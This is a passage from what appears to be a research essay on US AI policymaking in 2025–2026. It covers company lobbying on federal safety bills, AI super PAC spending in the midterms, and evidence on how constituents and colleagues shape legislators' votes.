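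States' rights mattered more to the governors and attorneys general, who were defending their own powers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* attributes the ban's defeat to opposition from governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers. Few of the states were mainly worried about catastrophe. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the 18 published reports of state AI committees and found that the reports covered AI's benefits more than its risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely.

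Concern about frontier AI therefore probably did not decide the vote. Safety groups won because governors, parents and musicians, who all had more influence in the Senate, also opposed the ban. Such a coalition can block a bill more easily than it can write one, because its members can oppose a proposal without agreeing on what should replace it. PYMNTS notes that a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed. Congress had still not passed a federal standard by early December 2026.

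### OpenAI's appeal to Congress

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to regulate it through mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and to pass them before adjourning (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). LaCasse reports that the company emailed congressional offices with the same message that day.

There is some evidence that OpenAI meant it. Lehane endorsed four California bills and said the company had previously declined to back some of them but reconsidered after recent jumps in AI's capabilities. OpenAI wants the federal rules to apply only to a few well-funded laboratories, including itself, which makes it harder to accuse the company of trying to burden small competitors. Lehane also wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which a company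 thinking only of next year's sales would have little reason to suggest.

Sceptics of OpenAI's call for national AI rules can point to the company's history and finances. In 2023 it asked for guardrails in public but lobbied against them in Brussels. By September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted, and investors like predictable rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules. The money is Brockman's, not the company's, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* suggests that the two positions are consistent if OpenAI's concern is which state rules pass.

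Lehane named four state bills but no federal one, and promised only to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". OpenAI could back a weak bill and still keep that promise, or break it by finding fault with every strong bill. The positions its lobbyists take on particular clauses, such as those on who chooses the assessors and who can stop a release, will be better evidence of what OpenAI wants than Lehane's appeal.

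### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had put its proposals into legislative language, so critics could check the clauses. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it to a small number of congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
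- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would check the laboratories' models, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.
- The law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights.

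Under these terms the government could not block a model that was about to cause $900 million of damage and seriously injure 40 people. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Calvin, quoted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

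Hashim argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would have needed another act of Congress.

Anthropic also had a reason to fear a powerful regulator. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* explains that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. A company in that position might sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also that officials would use a blocking power to punish it. Safety advocates and Anthropic could then disagree about the clause even if both were honest about the danger.

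Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, gave a similar reason in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill. He promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz, a critic of the draft, answered that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later.

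Other evidence suggests that Anthropic's concern is real. It backed SB 53 when no other large developer would, and it opposed the 2025 ban on state laws even though doing so caused it some political harm. Hashim, though critical, found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models escaping control and automated AI research. A purely self-interested author would have had little reason to add those parts. But they don't show that the rest of the draft was adequate, and Anthropic could be sincere about the danger and still write evaluation rules that it would find easy to meet.

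Drafting a bill for a congressional office is also a legislative subsidy, but the company then chooses the thresholds, the burden of proof and the agency in charge. A busy staff member may not notice what is missing. Even Amodei said in December that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He added that the team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that the draft's wording on state laws was too broad. Outside experts found the problems within days after Politico published the draft. Most drafts that lobbyists send to congressional offices never become public, so outside experts cannot check them.

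## Do legislators respond to voters and to election money?

Legislators depend on voters for re-election, even when a company drafts their bills. Voters can contact a legislator's office about an issue or vote based on it, and outside groups can pay for advertising to influence how they vote. Experiments have tested the effect of contacting legislators. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI-related election spending, though not a controlled experiment.

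### Calls and emails from constituents

In 2011 Michigan's legislature was considering a bill requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan (2015) describes an experiment, run with Richard Cole, that randomly assigned legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 phone calls from constituents. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) reports that all 148 legislators took part.

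Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 or 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, but that estimate is imprecise. If three-quarters of members voted for the bill and between a quarter and half of members were in the comparison group, a simple comparison would have a standard error of 7 or 8 points. Bergan and Cole adjusted for how conservative each member's other votes were, which makes the estimate more precise, but the true effect could still be only a few points or more than 20.

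The firm asked callers only to give their names and urge support for the bill. Legislators therefore learned little about bullying from the calls, but did learn that some of their voters cared. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22, which we would expect if legislators used the calls to find out whether anyone was paying attention. Bergan gives a similar explanation in an article for Bridge Michigan, that policymakers use contacts to judge public opinion.

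In an earlier New Hampshire experiment, described in *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces and randomly chose which of 120 state legislators its supporters would email. The emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 points, a larger effect than Zelizer found for briefings. Votes also matter more than the tweets that the college lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiments failed to get.

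Both bills were state measures, and Bergan warns that contacts would probably matter less on issues with more publicity or firmer party positions. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do. In 2013 a typical member received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week. If all 195,000 messages that ControlAI counts had gone to Congress, each member would have received about 365, fewer than in a normal week.

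### Midwives, motorcyclists and donors

Jeff Smith, a political scientist and former Missouri state senator, studied whether constituents' messages and donations predicted which bills passed. For *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith, 2015), he collected the correspondence of six Missouri legislators and controlled for the sponsor's party and whether the sponsor was a leader. Donations from groups on either side had no detectable effect, although Missouri then allowed unlimited contributions. Constituents' messages did predict whether a bill passed, especially messages against it.

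A bill with no opposing messages had an 82% predicted chance of passing. One opposing message lowered that to 75%, and 17 made failure almost certain. On the other side, the first supporting message raised the predicted chance only from 18% to 19%. (The two starting points differ because Smith estimated support and opposition separately.)

Seventeen letters probably did not defeat a bill by themselves. Constituents write about controversial bills, which also attract opposition from lobbyists and other legislators, and campaigners tend to organise letters when a bill is close to a vote. The Michigan experiment avoids this problem because researchers chose at random who received calls. Smith measured donations rather than lobbying because the quality of a lobbyist's contacts is hard to record. If donors on opposite sides cancelled each other out, money could have mattered without appearing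 in the results.

The most effective groups Smith saw as a senator were lay midwives, people who catch fish by hand, and motorcyclists who did not want to wear helmets. They spent nothing on politics and faced opponents such as big hospitals and the Humane Society. Each group won by getting hundreds of people to contact every legislator. After debating a midwifery bill for 20 minutes, Smith returned to his office to find nearly 100 angry emails.

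### Why a majority can lose

Legislators who want to keep their seats need to know how many people will change their vote over an issue, which an ordinary poll doesn't measure. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 favour a rule on AI and 30,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the rule, a legislator who backs it gains 700 votes and loses 1,500, a net loss of 800 despite siding with a large majority.

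Now suppose that 3% of supporters come to care enough about the rule to base their vote on it. That is 2,100 votes, so the legislator gains by backing the same rule, even though the poll would still show 70% in favour.

For years, most people who told pollsters they wanted AI regulation voted on prices, immigration or party loyalty, while AI companies had a direct interest in what each clause of a bill required. "Rules for AI" also covers many proposals, so a member could agree with the public that AI needs rules and still oppose every bill on offer. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, a June 2026 public radio report (Michigan Public), described agreement in both parties that Congress should set more rules, and federal bills that had stalled anyway.

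### How much voters cared in 2026

AI became much more important to voters during 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that more voters said the same of other subjects, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

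Those figures overstate how many votes AI decided. Voters could call several issues major factors, and someone who always votes Democratic may sincerely say that AI mattered without having changed their vote. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of extinction would give the same answer. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

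Candidates' advertising is better evidence that politicians noticed. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) identified 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about the power of technology companies. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies, and the report compares a count of races with a count of advertisements. But campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so the number that chose this one suggests it tested well.

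### Who paid for the AI super PACs

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and is the main super PAC network on the industry's side. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Gage lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network supports light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its method as supporting allies and punishing lawmakers who push state rules.

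Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers, and its founders set it up to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Gage. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because a large grant for a nonprofit's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on elections.

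Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets some of its money from technology workers and teachers' unions.

Published totals for AI election money range from about $70 million to more than $200 million, mostly because they count different things.

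| Total | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates that AI-focused super PACs reported to federal regulators | 6 November |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, as counted by Tech Influence Watch | 5 November |
| $107 million | Money that AI-focused PACs had raised, of which they had spent $55.5 million on federal races | Mid-August |
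| Over $200 million | Money that the two largest networks said they had raised | End of June |

The first figure comes from Gage, the second from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the third from *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) and the last from CNBC (2026). Another total in circulation, about $110 million, is too high for federal spending alone and close to what the PACs had raised by August, so it probably measures money raised or includes state races.

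The gap between $72 million and $79 million is small by comparison, and the counts for a single race show how it can arise. For the industry's spending on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, Gage gives $3.2 million from federal records, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million, and Stan gives $4.8 million. Trackers differ in which groups they include and how quickly they add new filings. They also miss some money. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* describes its total as a minimum, since nonprofits may not report for months and some states publish spending only occasionally. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a PAC backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, which a count of congressional races would leave out.

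Groups that favoured stricter rules spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million total, and groups that favoured lighter rules spent $27.9 million, although critics of the industry often describe the election as a flood of money against regulation.

### The race for New York's 12th District

A large part of this money went to one Democratic primary in June 2026, in which Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of what they spent on primaries.

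Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could say that it had kept one of the country's best-known AI legislators out of Congress, but voters still chose someone who wanted AI rules. Public First lost even though it outspent its opponents by nearly two to one.

We cannot tell from this race what either side's money achieved. Bores might have lost by more without Public First, or won if both networks had stayed away, and voters had reasons to prefer Lasher that had nothing to do with AI. State legislators elsewhere could draw opposite lessons from the race, since writing an AI law brought Bores $8 million in attacks and almost twice as much in support.

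Other primaries went badly for the industry too. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries in March and mostly lost (Brown, 2026). By late June, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

### What happened in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Public First's candidates won 10 of their 17 congressional races, and the result depended heavily on party.

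| Group | General-election result |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three competitive races Gage counts; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th District |
| Public First | 10 of 17 congressional candidates won; its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five of its targets lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

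Gage adds the last two rows to get 11 wins in 11 attempts. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 attempts covered ten targets, nine of them Republicans.

Voters opposed data centres even more clearly. The industry lost 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot in ten states, almost 20 of which were in Ohio, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into the city's charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large operators seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

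These votes are the most direct evidence of what the public wanted, because voters were deciding only on data centres. But opponents are most likely to collect signatures where a project is planned and they expect to win, so the places that voted were not a random sample.

### Winning races and having influence

A group can get a high win rate by supporting candidates who were likely to win anyway. If it backs ten candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning, it should expect nine victories even if its money has no effect. If each had a 50% chance, seven victories would be better evidence of influence, but a group with no influence would still win at least seven about one time in six.

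Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI groups, claimed that its side had won 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The November results are therefore a weak test of whether AI money can decide an election, and the industry's primary campaigns are a better one.

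A low win rate doesn't prove that a group's election spending failed. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama. He won the primary but lost the general election to a Democrat. Whether the spending succeeded depends on what Public First wanted from it.

The national swing to the Democrats makes the results even harder to interpret. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count from the morning after the election, when at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. Gage later put the Democrats' gains in the House at over 40 seats. In such a year, a group that picked vulnerable Republicans at random would have seen most of them lose. Gage makes the same point about the populist groups' perfect record.

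Election money may have its largest effect on politicians it is never spent against. Suppose a super PAC spends $8 million to defeat the sponsor of one bill, and 200 other legislators become 5 percentage points less likely to sponsor a similar bill as a result. On average, ten fewer legislators would sponsor one, and nobody could identify them from the spending records. This could happen even if the targeted sponsor won the race, as long as the other legislators wanted to avoid a similar campaign against them.

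This fear depends on the spender's reputation. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that legislators now have much less reason to be afraid, and Hashim expects the same to be true of Leading the Future. That is plausible, but a member in a close race may still fear being the target of that much spending.

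### Has any legislator changed position?

No member of Congress appears to have publicly attributed a change of position on AI to the super PACs or to the election results. This is weak evidence that none changed position for those reasons, because few politicians would admit to giving way to a donor, and by early December 2026 the newly elected Congress had not yet met.

So far there are mostly predictions and advice. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, because the Democrats' large majorities will have less need to compromise. Two days after the election, former White House press secretary Sean Spicer argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans should write President Trump's AI accord into law (Spicer, 2026). Spicer is not a member of Congress, so his opinion article does not show how legislators will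 vote.

Donors changed their behaviour more visibly than legislators did. After the primaries, the AI networks sharply cut their spending on congressional races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that this was a response to public hostility. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign and says it will be active in 2028.

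Elections can also change what a legislature does by changing who is in it. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support. He wrote both bills before Public First backed him, so he didn't need to be persuaded or pressured to care about frontier AI. He could have a considerable effect on Congress, particularly if he joins a relevant committee. How much credit Public First deserves depends on whether he would have won without its support.

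The election was less helpful to Public First's plan to win over both parties. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July the group announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. Pete Ricketts kept his Senate seat in Nebraska, but most of the Republican candidates the group backed lost, so fewer Republicans in the new Congress have reason to return its support.

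Once the new Congress starts work, researchers could run a better test by comparing returning members' cosponsorship of AI bills before and after the election. If voters' anger moved them, the change should be largest among members whose districts had a data-centre measure or a close race. If fear of the industry had held them back, it should be largest among those whom Leading the Future had opposed or threatened.

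### From data centres to catastrophic risk

Anger about data centres and jobs could help pass rules on catastrophic risk. A legislator who has campaigned against technology companies loses little by voting for any bill those companies dislike. Leaders may give AI floor time once they think the subject wins votes. Some voters also do not separate the issues. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that people resented both data centres and AI systems whose makers say the technology will take jobs "and maybe kill us all".

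But the campaign messages were mostly about other things. Tech Oversight found that the most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates did warn of AI's dangers, and others called for pauses on data centres or promised to protect children. According to Gage, the populist groups think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Higher taxes on AI companies or public ownership could satisfy someone with that view, but neither would make a model easier to control.

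The remedies also differ. A legislator can answer complaints about electricity bills by making data centres pay for their own power, and can then tell voters the problem has been dealt with. Schiff's study of tweets also gives some reason for doubt, because it found stronger evidence that Congress followed the public on economics than on ethics.

The New York primary is the most encouraging case for people worried about catastrophe, since both leading candidates campaigned on AI safety. But this was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and one of the candidates had written an AI safety law. The result is weak evidence about a general election in rural Ohio, where a voter may have seen a ballot measure on data centres and heard nothing about frontier models.

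Restrictions on data centres might slow frontier AI even if the people who vote for them never think about extinction. Hashim reports that after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But developers could build in friendlier states or abroad, or keep training more capable models on the computers they already have. A moratorium on construction would not require them to test those models first.

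## How do colleagues and parties shape a legislator's view?

Legislators vote on many bills that they have had no time to study and that no voter or donor has mentioned to them. Zelizer recounts that in 1971 the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution praising Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, for "unconventional techniques involving population control". Representative Tom Moore had written it as a prank on his colleagues.

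Members who face an unfamiliar bill often follow the advice or vote of a trusted colleague who knows the subject. If they do this on AI, persuading one respected specialist could change several other votes. But people who trust each other's advice usually agree in the first place, so two colleagues who vote alike may have reached the same view independently.

### Following an officemate

Random assignment solves this problem. In the legislature where Zelizer briefed members on veterans bills, most members shared a suite with one or two colleagues from their own party. Members were randomly assigned to briefings on each bill, so whether their officemates were briefed was also random. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* combines this experiment with a second one in the same legislature, covering 32 bills in total. The dissertation version reports the following effects on cosponsorship,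 compared with members in offices where nobody was briefed on the bill.

| Percentage points (standard error) | All bills | Bills that failed in committee | Bills that reached the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the member briefed | +4.7 (2.0) | +5.2 (2.2) | +3.4 (3.3) |
| Only an officemate briefed | +3.7 (1.8) | +0.3 (1.9) | +8.6 (2.9) |
| Both briefed | +10.3 (3.1) | +9.5 (3.6) | +13.9 (5.0) |

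At these rates, a campaign that briefed one member in each of 100 two-person offices would gain about five cosponsors among the members it briefed and nearly four among their officemates. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, describes this as eight officemates for every ten legislators convinced. That ratio is very uncertain, because the effect on officemates could plausibly range from almost nothing to 7 percentage points.

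Members received their briefings between weeks five and eight of a 14-week session. Those who responded began to cosponsor bills in about week eight or nine, and their officemates followed from week ten or twelve. The officemates seem to have copied a position once they saw it, mostly on bills that were heading for a vote. Staff may have helped spread the information. Zelizer told Grossmann, who hosts a politics podcast for the Niskanen Center, that the members' assistants sat in one room and talked all day.

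One result in Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* (2018) is a reason for caution. In the second experiment, an outside advocate's briefing raised cosponsorship by 0.7 points among the members who heard it, but by 4.4 points among their officemates. A briefing that doesn't persuade the members who hear it should rarely persuade their officemates, so at least one of these figures is probably due to chance.

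Zelizer expects cues to matter much less on prominent or contested issues, where members have better information of their own. Frontier AI was obscure in most statehouses in 2021 but no longer was by 2026.

### Colleagues who become experts

Committee vacancies in Congress offer a natural test of whether members follow a colleague's expertise. When a member dies, resigns or changes committees in the middle of a session, their replacement starts learning about the committee's subjects, while little else in Congress changes. Fong's *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* studied 289 of these appointments between 1979 and 2015. Fong checked whether colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills began voting with that member more often on the committee's subjects than similar pairs of legislators did.

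These pairs had already agreed on 73.5% of votes, and their agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points, or about four changed votes per colleague. The average member had about 46 such sources of advice across all committees. From these figures, Fong estimates that cues decide 18.4% of votes in Congress, with a plausible range of 5.4% to 31.5%.

The estimate for Congress as a whole is less certain than the 2.9-point figure. It assumes that each trusted colleague changes different votes, but three colleagues on one committee who all recommend voting no can change a member's vote only once. On the other hand, newcomers to a committee know less than its long-serving members, whose advice may carry more weight.

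Fong found no sign that members also follow an expert to keep an ally happy. If they did, the effect should be strongest when the expert often cosponsors the follower's bills and could stop doing so, but there was no evidence of that pattern.

A campaign would need to choose its specialist carefully. In Fong's data, one-fifth of members received two-thirds of the connections and 35% had no regular followers, so persuading a random member would often bring only that member's vote. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, is an obvious person for other Republicans to consult. But specialists have usually formed their own views and are harder to persuade than beginners. If a specialist is sceptical of catastrophic risk, colleagues may follow them.

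Organisations can also provide cues. Members of Congress send one another "Dear Colleague" letters seeking support for their bills, and often list the groups that have endorsed those bills. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019), in *Cue-Taking in Congress*, found that endorsements from well-connected groups help a bill gain cosponsors early in the process, when members know little about it.

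### Talking across party lines

Fong found that legislators take cues across party lines. When a member joined a committee, agreement with their regular cosponsors in the other party rose by 4.5 points. Agreement with those in their own party rose by 1.4 points, which could be chance. A colleague from the same party usually recommends what the party leaders already want, so the advice changes few votes. Members are more likely to learn something new from a colleague in the other party, but fewer members have had such cross-party connections since 2010.

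Zelizer tested how organised discussion affects legislators' support for bills. Sixteen first-term state legislators in a bipartisan caucus proposed 45 bills, and a random draw selected one bill from each member for the group to discuss. Zelizer reasoned that legislators get most of their information from their own leaders and friends, so they know least about the other party's bills and have the most to learn from discussing them. Discussion increased support for the bills and appeared to make the coalitions behind them less partisan.

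Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs re-analysed the data from the two experiments in the published version of this research and confirmed its main results. Re-analysing the same data can catch mistakes but cannot show that the method would work in another legislature. People who join a bipartisan caucus are also more willing than most to listen to the other party.

### Advice from other states

Legislators take advice from colleagues in other states too. A Colorado representative used tips from Vermont to help pass a ban on plastic bags, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Lawmakers Get Far-Flung Help to Pass Environmental Bills* (2021).

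Gopal and Desmarais, in *Registered Report*, designed an experiment to test whether support for environmental policies spreads through such contacts. They collected 15 policy letters that 761 state legislators had signed between 2010 and 2020, and treated two legislators as connected if they had signed together more often than expected by chance. They planned to email legislators to ask whether they supported a bill from another state. Emails chosen at random would also mention that a connected colleague supported it. *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation* (2024) is the published account of the experiment.

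Unlike stories such as the one from Colorado, this design can separate the effect of a colleague's name from the effect of the bill's merits. But most of the signatories were Democrats, so the experiment mainly tests how ideas spread among allies. Replying to an email is also a smaller commitment than sponsoring a bill.

The "Frontier AI Legislators" chat, which Alex Bores started in 2025, works in a similar way. Axios reported that it had nine members from seven states: New York, Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado, Vermont, California and Rhode Island. Bores had noticed that lobbyists were travelling from state to state and sometimes telling legislators different things, so the members now compare what they hear.

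Their advice changed at least one bill. Bores and a cosponsor of New York's RAISE Act thought its section on outside audits had become too weak. Other members of the chat worried that this weak version would become the most any state could ask for, and partly for that reason the sponsors left the section out and saved it for another bill. This is Bores's own account, but it explains a specific decision.

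The chat mainly helps legislators who already want AI rules. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, said it made her less intimidated by the lobbying that AI bills attract. The chat had no Republican members, so its advice did not reach Republicans.

### How the parties saw AI in 2021

Democrats and Republicans in state legislatures once held fairly similar views on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* invited all 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021. Only 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2%. They came from 44 states, but not from California or Texas, and 65% were Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

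| Share of respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data-privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
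| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Across both parties combined, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate it, and about uses tied to older disputes over policing and defence. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support expanding the government's expertise in AI.

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so gaps of up to about 17 points could be due to chance. The parties may therefore have differed more on ethical risks than the table shows. People who answer a survey about AI are also likely to be unusually interested in AI.

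### What turns AI into a party fight

Jacobson and colleagues also studied debates over five state laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can set the parties against each other: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy field they place the issue in.

In 2019, an Idaho bill on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial nearly failed because of how it defined the problem. It originally required proof that these tools were free of bias, but opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, and the bill only narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then agreed to drop the requirement and focus on transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the tools gave each factor. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the revised bill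 unanimously.

The choice of policy tool divided legislators in Illinois. In 2019 members of both parties supported a bill that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later a new bill required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

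Two Colorado bills show that who takes part in a debate can affect whether legislators vote with their party. In 2021 insurers and chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in AI-based insurance pricing, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and the only two opposing witnesses came from the company Clearview AI and a trade association. Republicans split on the bill, even though it paused purchases of the technology and was stricter than many rules they had resisted.

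The facial-recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made the debate less like the usual argument about crime. Similarly, in Idaho, a witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. This interested some legislators who had opposed the bill there, because the debate was now about how government used technology and not only about criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this strategy "subsystem shopping", which means placing an issue in whichever policy field offers the best chance of success.

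These cases cannot show which of the four matters most, because the two Colorado bills differed in all of them at once. The researchers also chose only laws that had passed, so they missed any bills that party conflict had killed. Business interests may also explain some of the agreement. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft Idaho's bill because the algorithms threatened its members' business, so Republicans who usually listen to industry had an industry group asking them to regulate.

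Legislators who agree on a mild rule can also have different aims. Democrats may accept it as a first step, while Republicans may hope it will prevent a stricter rule. In Illinois, Democratic representative Flowers warned that merely notifying applicants could give employers an excuse to use AI without dealing with discrimination. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act likewise gave several reasons for it, and they might not agree on a proposal to block dangerous models.

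None of the five laws dealt with loss of control, but the strategy could apply to it. Members of both parties raised the subject at the June 2025 hearing of the House committee on China, so Republicans seem comfortable discussing it as a national security issue. But legislators who approach it that way may also adopt the usual national security remedies and concentrate on beating China.

### Is AI risk becoming a party issue?

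Jacobson and colleagues think the period of easy agreement is ending. They cite research that found legislators' party and ideology had a growing influence on state AI policy, and a 2025 speech in Paris in which Vice President Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Lobbying has also become better organised since 2022, and more demanding proposals have replaced milder ones.

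Other evidence suggests that views on AI are less partisan. In the surveys of local officials by Hatz and colleagues, the gap between the parties on regulating AI fell from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023, because support rose faster among Republicans. The 2026 scan of congressional statements found that taking AGI seriously did not follow party lines.

Republicans have also disagreed openly about preemption. Before the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025, some opposed preemption to defend state powers and others because they distrusted large technology companies. Either kind of Republican might support AI rules but reject the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws, so a vote against the bill would not necessarily mean a lack of concern about AI.

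The 2026 elections may have widened the gap between the parties. Democrats campaigned heavily against technology companies, and most of the Republicans backed by the pro-regulation group Public First lost. Regulating AI companies is therefore becoming more closely associated with Democrats. It is less clear whether the same is true of concern about losing control of AI, which few candidates made their main message. Congress has held too few floor votes on frontier AI for voting records to settle the question.

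### What party support gains and loses

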